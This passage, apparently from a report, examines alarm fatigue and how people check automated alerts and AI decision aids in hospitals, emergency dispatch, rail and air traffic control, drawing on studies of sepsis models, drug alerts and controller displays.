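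Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 audible alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal at most of the electrodes, accounted for 5,725 of them. But even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
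| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

A nurse who distrusted all six alarms equally would be making a serious mistake, because the ventricular fibrillation alarm was correct about two-thirds of the time.

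Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. Guidelines recommend drugs for ventricular tachycardia in hospital only when it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues set aside one patient whose implanted device had quickly ended 334 episodes. Of the remaining 168 true alarms, 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Roughly one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 290 signaled such an emergency. Under the cost rule, a perfect check is still better than ignoring the alarm if missing such an emergency is more than 290 times as bad as the burden of checking. A possible death is easily that bad, but a nurse with several patients may not be able to check every alarm.

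Checking the screen could also mislead nurses. The monitors recorded seven leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, but displayed only two. The movement of brushing teeth can produce what looks like a dangerous rhythm in six leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one lead was clear, and often that lead was not on the screen. A nurse who compared such an alarm with the displayed leads would probably have confirmed it, so looking at the patient would have been a better check.

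Hospital staff could have prevented some of the alarms by changing the settings. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the standard limit of 130. Over six days, this patient's monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have prevented many of them.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. They do describe a death at another hospital, which the press reported in 2010. The monitor had given several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, suggests that the problem persists. Of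 the 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 found mostly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them.

### Repeated reminders or too much work?

Alert fatigue could have at least two causes. People may have too much information to sort through, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. These clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

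Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30% lower acceptance rate for each additional reminder. For example, a clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the expected acceptance rate would be 14%, and the number accepted would fall slightly, to 0.56 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared clinicians without changing how many reminders they received, and those who received more may also have had patients with more complicated problems.

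About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference to acceptance.

That is weak evidence against an effect of workload, because annual totals don't show how rushed a clinician is. Someone who works two days a week can see few patients in a year but have very little time for each. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, both of which changed how people treated alarms in the laboratory. Their results are stronger evidence for reducing repeated alerts than against an effect of workload.

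Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians gradually stopped noticing reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That one was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so a new one may never have seemed new. Ancker and colleagues also cite a different result for alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

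After clinicians had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians overlook true alerts. Habit may explain the repeated overrides here, but a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together also has no reason to decide again at every renewal. The records can't show which explanation is correct.

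Timing can also make a useful reminder easy to dismiss. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one staff member described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update the resuscitation status instead. Another felt no alert fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A survey about fatigue alone would have missed this disuse.

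### When is an override right?

An override is an error only if the alert was relevant and the clinician had no good reason to go ahead despite it. Researchers have to examine patients' records to find out how often overrides are errors.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The reviewers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results may not apply to other prescribers. Across the practices, prescribers accepted 40% of alerts, compared with less than 1% of drug warnings in New York. The Harvard practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, which may explain part of this difference.

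Accepting an alert can be a mistake too. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers considered only 28 of 382 medication alerts clinically relevant. A low figure was likely because they had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, and even if all 28 relevant ones were among these, the other 154 were irrelevant.

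Overrides that reviewers consider inappropriate seem to be more dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, gives figures for five types of alert. Definite or potential harm from a medicine followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that tried to lower its total override rate might therefore persuade doctors to obey irrelevant alerts without preventing the smaller number of dangerous overrides.

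### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike drug alerts, which mostly follow fixed rules, sepsis alerts are forecasts. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how the model performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving it a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. At that precision, staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it.

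Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already recognised the problem. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 stays it flagged.

The burden looks even heavier when staff want to know who will develop sepsis soon. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold would have to assess 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours. Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more cases than the two thirds that this one missed. Epic also pointed to a study at another health system in which deaths from sepsis fell by 4% with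 the model.

Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

Other hospitals obtained similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines three studies with 922,754 patients or stays. The pooled result is 0.65, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

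### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

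| Health system | Share with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Precision | High scores to check per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the measure of separation. At the same recall, the old version's precision was only 7% to 14%, but at least 74% of the patients the new version flagged still did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the lowest false-alarm rate but not the highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there.

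The values in the last column are high because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for five hours produces about 20 high scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many evaluations count patients instead of predictions, so they show little of this repetition. Hospitals can silence further alerts for eight hours after the first one. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

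The 60% recall is also somewhat inflated. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the cases. If those patients count as misses, recall there drops to about 42%.

The definition of sepsis may also have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered tests for infection and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert could have prompted those orders and so helped a false alarm count as correct. The proportion of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

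### Can imprecise sepsis alerts help patients?

Low precision doesn't necessarily make staff ignore an alert. Johns Hopkins researchers studied a different sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at five hospitals. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022), clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38%.

Among more than 6,800 patients with sepsis, deaths were 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the symptoms were obvious or the ward was well staffed, and either could have improved survival on its own.

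Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. COMPOSER withholds a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, a feature that had reduced false alarms in earlier tests. Nurses received its alerts and decided whether to call a doctor. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts a month on average. Nurses closed about 6% of the alerts without giving a response and chose to notify a doctor immediately for more than half.

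During the five months with alerts, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. The death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical model's prediction that the death rate would have risen without the alerts. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

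The San Diego team later added a language model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes when COMPOSER is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that clinicians then answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. This suggests that precision improved but doesn't prove it, because clinicians can agree with a false alert. The time patients waited for antibiotics did not change significantly.

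The newest study of Epic's model in use, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), compares about four months in which clinicians could see the scores with the preceding 14 months. While the scores were visible, 1.21% of all inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected (43.5% instead of 47.0%), so the alerts did not seem to cause widespread overtreatment.

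Deaths among inpatients fell by a third, which seems too large a drop for the alerts alone to explain. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for a little under half of hospital deaths. If the proportion was similar here, the alerts would have had to prevent about 70% of deaths among patients with sepsis to account for the whole drop. Other changes at the hospitals, or a healthier group of patients, probably contributed.

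Randomised trials give stronger evidence, but the effects they show are smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis warning also notified a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. Boussina and colleagues' account of the same trial indicates that the warning came from Epic's sepsis score. An imprecise model may therefore help when a particular person is responsible for responding, though the trial did not test the warning and the pharmacist separately.

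In a Thai trial from the same review, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68% with alerts, but the median wait fell by only four minutes. British evidence is mixed. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examines sepsis screening at several groups of National Health Service hospitals. After adjustment for existing trends, deaths fell significantly in two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

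### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A sepsis alert may leave staff hours to act, but an emergency dispatcher has to recognise a cardiac arrest during the call to tell the caller how to do chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second.

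Over 16 months, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were about a cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. It recognised 85.0% of these arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were right, while dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the cases they identified as an arrest.

When the model flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly displayed or withheld the alert. A dispatcher who accepted the alert was supposed to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the arrest was real.

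| | Alert displayed | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Instructions for chest compressions given | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The model had detected the arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but displaying the alert did not make the dispatchers any faster.

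Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They say that they should have given dispatchers more training, and that dispatchers needed confidence in the model and fewer false alarms. They also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool gave no explanation for its alerts, so dispatchers could not see what had triggered them.

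Low compliance is a plausible explanation, but the trial also had little room to show a benefit. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points. Since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without seeing the alert, even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts could have helped dispatchers catch most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, or none of them.

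The dispatchers did better on these calls than on all arrests (77.5%), which suggests that the model tended to detect the same arrests as they did. Its extra recall was therefore less useful than it appears from the overall figures.

Dispatchers also had few chances to learn when to trust the alerts. During the trial, the system displayed about five a day across the whole centre, and roughly one of those was right, so few dispatchers can have seen many true ones.

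If dispatchers had followed every alert during the trial, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency calls, an increase of 2.7%. Many people would accept 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, provided that the extra calls did not delay ambulances for other patients. The false alarms were also less wasteful than one would expect from their number, because dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac arrest response to almost two thirds of those calls.

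Blomberg and colleagues advised further work before other centres adopted such a tool. European guidelines from the same year nevertheless recommended that dispatch centres consider AI for recognising cardiac arrests, according to *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*.

### Guam, 1997

Organisations sometimes deal with false alarms by switching the system off or restricting it. IFATCA reports that some air navigation providers do this. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam's airport at night, in an area where such a restriction was in force. FAA's *Boeing 747-300* records that 228 of the 254 people on board died.

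The airport had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The FAA had inhibited it because of concerns about its reliability. FlightGlobal reports that controllers had turned off the sound because of nuisance alerts, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributes the inhibition to the FAA. In either account, no controller heard a warning and dismissed it.

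The NTSB found that a working system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before the crash (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). In the European incidents that Aveneau and colleagues studied, controllers and pilots together took about 20 seconds to respond to a conflict alert. A similar response would have left the crew about 40 seconds to climb. The response might have taken longer at Guam, because the aircraft had already switched to the tower's radio frequency and the approach controller might have had to pass the warning on. A controller used to nuisance alerts also might not have believed this one.

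The inhibition was only a contributing factor. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check his actions. Those checks were more important because the part of the landing system that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service. The captain was also tired, and the airline had not trained its crews adequately.

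The approach controller made mistakes unrelated to the warning system. He did not tell the crew their position when he cleared them for the approach, did not mention a rain shower he had seen in their path, and stopped monitoring the flight after handing it to the tower. The NTSB found that following procedures strictly might have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The inhibited warning would have been a last defence after the people involved had missed several earlier chances to avoid the accident.

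### Washington, 2009

NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) examines an accident near Fort Totten station in Washington on 22 June 2009, in which a Metro train hit a stopped train. The alarms were working, but there were too many of them.

Electrical circuits in the track detect trains, and an automatic system uses this information to keep the trains apart. One circuit failed to detect a train on it. The system gave that train a speed command of zero, so it stopped. Because the system did not register that the track was occupied, it let the train behind keep moving towards the stopped train.

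The control centre's computer routinely gave a large number of alarms about failed track circuits. The NTSB concluded that, because of these alarms and the design of the computer system, nobody could reasonably have expected the controllers to foresee the collision or warn the drivers. The controllers had no clear warning, because the alarms indicated only that a circuit had failed, and nothing distinguished this failure from the many harmless ones.

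Disregard that built up over time did matter. The NTSB found that Metro's managers had given malfunctions in the train control system a low priority, which had probably weakened the response of technicians and control centre staff to such faults. Crews had recently worked on track circuits near the accident site but did not use Metro's improved test, which would have revealed that the circuit there was failing to detect trains. Fewer alarms might have helped controllers notice the fault, but the test would have let Metro repair the circuit before the two trains came near each other.

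## What makes checking easier without inviting blind acceptance?

If Metro's crews had used the improved test, the controllers in Washington would have had no faulty circuit to notice. Organisations can't remove every error this way, so designers also try to make the remaining ones easier to catch. A remedy should make plausibility checks easier while people still catch the tool's errors. Effort alone is a misleading measure, because it also falls when people stop checking. In Ong and colleagues' study, clinicians felt less burdened with a chatbot even on cases where it led them to give up a right answer. The number of errors caught can also be misleading. In the chemical plant experiment, students who checked nearly every alarm made few wrong decisions but completed fewer orders.

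### Showing how sure the tool is

An operator who knows only a tool's overall record has to treat all its outputs alike. A graded alarm separates them by giving one signal for a likely event and another for a possible one. With the hypothetical loose threshold for go-around forecasts, controllers would get 28 correct alerts and 199 false ones in 10,000 approaches. Suppose the screen showed the 17 alerts that also pass the strict threshold in red and the other 210 in yellow. The table applies the cost rule with the earlier losses of 100 for ignoring a true alert, 10 for following a false one, and 2 for a check in quiet periods or 8 in busy ones.

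| Alert | Right | False | Precision | Best response when quiet | Best response when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one colour | 28 | 199 | 12% | Check | Check |
| Red | 15 | 2 | 88% | Follow | Follow |
| Yellow | 13 | 197 | 6% | Check | Ignore |

In a busy period, the colours save the controller all 227 checks and lower the total loss from 1,816 to 1,320. But the controller then ignores 13 real go-arounds that a perfect check would have caught. An airport might prefer the single colour if it loses much more from an unexpected go-around than the controller does.

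Adding a less urgent level of alarm can also increase interruptions. In the simulation by Willems and colleagues, controllers complained of nuisance alerts only when the main screen showed alerts from the older algorithm, which gave yellow warnings as well as red ones.

McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested continually updated confidence information. Their aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require largely opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can cause the stall the pilot is trying to avoid. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its current confidence level.

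The pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. The difference in stalls is stronger evidence than a trust questionnaire, because a stall is a failure of the task. These results don't show that checking took less effort, since a changing display is one more thing to watch.

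Confidence information helps only if errors are more common when confidence is low. Suppose an aid gives 300 outputs, 60 of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain. If 50 of the errors are among the marked outputs, an operator can catch five-sixths of the errors by checking a third of the outputs. If the marks are unrelated to accuracy, only about 20 errors will be among the marked outputs, and an operator who checks only those will accept the other 40.

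### Citations and stated confidence in office work

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) calculated how much review work this kind of information could save in offices. Four AI models did six document tasks of the sort that financial firms do every day, such as extracting terms from a fund's offering document or working out whether a balance agrees with a list of transactions. In the first version, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to quote a source passage for each item and state its confidence. The third added a step in which the model reread its answers and corrected them.

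The calculation assumes that a reviewer starts with the items with the lowest confidence and stops when the remaining errors are expected to amount to no more than 1% of items. Ahuja set the stopping point on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version | Items correct | Share to review | Tests that stayed within the error limit | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
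| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With a self-check as well | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% figure follows from the method, because without stated confidence the reviewer can't tell which outputs to check first. A sensible reviewer might still skip some of the plain version's output, since all the models extracted the fixed fields without error, so the real saving could be smaller than half. Ahuja describes the self-checking version as the only one that fails to stay within the error limit, but it exceeded the limit only once more than the version with citations and confidence did.

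Ahuja had no human reviewers, and the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error in the items they check. At 94.8% accuracy, 1,000 items contain 52 errors. If 10 of these are in the unreviewed items, the reviewed items contain the other 42. A reviewer who misses a quarter of those 42 leaves about 10 more errors, which doubles the final error rate from 1% to 2%. Misses on this scale are plausible, because almost half of the medical students who opened the drug reference entry contradicting a false alert still obeyed the alert.

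The models' stated confidence was also a weak guide. Ahuja measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct item had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the models gave both citations and confidence, the average was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and Ahuja's standard of 0.7 for real use. For summaries of real company filings, it was 0.52. About 7% of the quoted passages did not appear in the source document. Even a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the model read it correctly, though it can save the reviewer from searching for the right page.

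One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because its answer matched the mistake. All the automatic checks had passed, but Ahuja found the error because a result looked implausible.

The 49% figure can't be applied to fast work. A document reviewer can sort a whole batch by confidence and leave the doubtful items until there is time, whereas a controller gets alerts one by one and has to deal with each as it arrives. The version with a self-check took 22 seconds in total to produce its answer, most of the average 26 seconds that European controllers had between a conflict alert and the loss of separation en route. Sepsis alerts are closer to Ahuja's setting, because staff often have hours and could start with the patients whose scores are highest. For fast work too, an organisation needs to find out, before installing a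 confidence display, whether the tool's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Explanations and the controller's own plan

An explanation can show an operator where a tool has gone wrong, or it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results of MAHALO, a European research project that tested explanations on 36 working air traffic controllers in two countries (35 according to the abstract of the project's guidelines). The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts between aircraft and trained a model on those solutions. Controllers then received advice that followed their own style, the average style of the group or a calculated optimum. The display showed the advice as a simple line, a diagram of the possible solutions, or the diagram with text.

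On average, the added explanation did not change how controllers responded to the advice. They responded more positively when the advice kept aircraft about as far apart as they would have themselves. The explanation mattered only in combination with this match, because it helped controllers compare the advice with their own preferences.

The explanation thus helped controllers check the advice against their own habits, but those habits may be wrong or worse than what the advice proposes. The trials measured acceptance, workload ratings and survey answers, so they can't show whether controllers with the diagram would have caught more errors.

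Cocchioni and colleagues found the greatest benefit when the advice was personalized and came with little explanation, and they conclude that transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. But the controller has to decide whether it does, and an aid that copies the controller makes this harder. If a controller regularly underestimates the effect of a strong tailwind, an aid trained on that controller's solutions may make the same mistake, and its advice will look right to the controller. The danger is small if the aid copies only a harmless preference, such as keeping aircraft 8 miles apart instead of 6. Cocchioni and colleagues also advise against making imitation the main aim, and want the system to explain any advice that departs from the controller's preference.

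Their guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This saves the controller from having to compare two finished plans, but it also leaves them without a plan of their own to test the advice against, so they may accept more errors. When time is short, the guidelines suggest showing only how far apart the advice would leave the aircraft.

### Heat maps and brain activity

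In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training as they looked at proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. A program generated many possible sets of flight paths, kept and varied the better ones, and proposed the best it found. The plain display showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the program had tried, with green for path changes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red for those that did not.

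A controller could use the heat map to see why an aircraft should turn right and not left. A red area to the left meant that a left turn would bring the aircraft too close to another one.

Cartocci and colleagues calculated workload by dividing the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to rise with mental effort by the strength of one that tends to fall. This ratio was significantly lower with the heat map for both experts and students, although the effect was small compared with the differences between people. Participants were also more willing to use the tool with the heat map, though this difference was only just statistically significant. They did not expect the heat map to improve their work more than the plain display would.

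The interviews were less favourable. The experts ultimately preferred the plain display and warned that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide important information. Participants thought it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. Some, especially students, began to doubt their own solution when the program proposed a different one.

The lower workload could mean that the heat map made the proposal easier to check. It could also mean that seeing so much green reassured people, so they examined the proposal less. To tell these apart, researchers would have to include some wrong proposals and count how often people accepted them, which this experiment did not do. The heat map comes from the same calculation as the proposal, so if the program has the wrong altitude for one aircraft, it may both colour a dangerous path green and recommend it.

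### What controllers noticed about Hawk and Falcon

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers think aloud while watching two experimental AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, calculates complete plans for all the aircraft together. For each aircraft, the display highlighted the others that the agent treated as relevant because they might come too close. With Falcon, it also drew the planned paths.

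The highlighting let the controllers find particular mistakes. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

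Falcon's display showed more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret". The controllers found Hawk easier to follow, partly because it is a simpler agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the drawn plans. Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary and give no error rates. The controllers were also only watching, with no traffic of their own to handle while they worked out what the agent was doing.

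### When an explanation is worth reading

The highlighted aircraft worked as an explanation because controllers could judge for themselves, at a glance, whether two aircraft were likely to meet, without repeating the agent's calculation. The false conflict alert for a climbing aircraft could be explained the same way. If the screen showed the path the program had assumed, continuing through the level where the aircraft was due to stop, the controller would immediately see what the program had left out.

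An explanation that operators can't compare with their own knowledge mostly just gives them more to read. In the baggage experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, the explanation made students slower and no better at detecting weapons, probably because it didn't help them decide about any particular bag. In the spacecraft experiments, the background screens showed evidence that could contradict the adviser, and people who had seen these screens accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

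When a tool is nearly always right, explaining every output makes operators spend most of their reading time on correct outputs. Suppose reading an explanation takes five seconds and one output in 100 is wrong. The operator then spends 500 seconds reading explanations for each error, and will catch the error only if the explanation reveals it. Showing explanations on request, as seven of the nine controllers in the go-around interviews wanted, avoids most of that reading, but it helps only people who already suspect that something is wrong. A display could instead show an explanation automatically when the advice differs from what the operator usually does, but this would miss errors that match the operator's habits.

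Direct tests are scarce. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 studies from the previous ten years that dealt with explanations, trust or situational awareness. Only seven covered explanations, only 11 involved users in assessing the system, and two were about railways.

### Making AI agents ration their alarms

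Operators have more time to check each alarm when there are fewer of them. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which contestants wrote AI agents to run a simulated electricity grid for a week at a time, while an opponent disconnected power lines at random moments. If an agent wasn't confident that it could keep the grid working, it could send an alarm to an imaginary human operator, but the rules limited how many alarms it could send.

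Each alarm used up one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 a day. An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The ideal was 35 minutes, to give the operator time to study the problem. An agent got 100 points for avoiding failure and lost 200 for failing without a valid alarm. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid the rest.

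The best two agents each got through 16 of 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78.

By these figures, the winner sent roughly 80 alarms, so most did not come shortly before a blackout. Those alarms weren't necessarily useless, because the agent may have been in real difficulty and then recovered. But an operator who started a 35-minute study after each one would usually have found that the grid survived anyway.

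The budget also caused some misses. The runner-up had less than one unit left, and so could not send an alarm, 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one scenario it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and then ran out. A cap on alarms is certain to reduce interruptions, but it can block true alarms as well as false ones.

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules with two other agents, both of which failed in all 24 scenarios. One agent took no action. With it, a rule that looked for overloaded lines after a disconnection gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios, and an improved rule that simulated further disconnections did so in 21. The other agent simulated its options and took corrective action, and with it the same rules gave valid alarms in only 10 and 13 scenarios. This agent had solved many of the obvious problems, so the simple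 rule wasted alarms on them, and the remaining failures were harder to predict.

No human operator took part in the competition. The researchers set the size and refill rate of the alarm budget, which was the same whether the imaginary operator was busy or idle. The competition therefore measured how well agents can ration alarms, but not how much effort this saves people or how many errors they would catch. Its results do give a reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, since even the winner failed without a valid warning three times in eight.

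### An assistant that changes with the workload

Automation can also free time for checking by taking over routine work when operators are busy. CODA, an experimental assistant for en-route air traffic controllers, does this by adjusting how much it handles on its own. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe three modes. In manual mode, the assistant only watches and informs. In the middle mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for the controller's approval. In the strongest mode, it takes over the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

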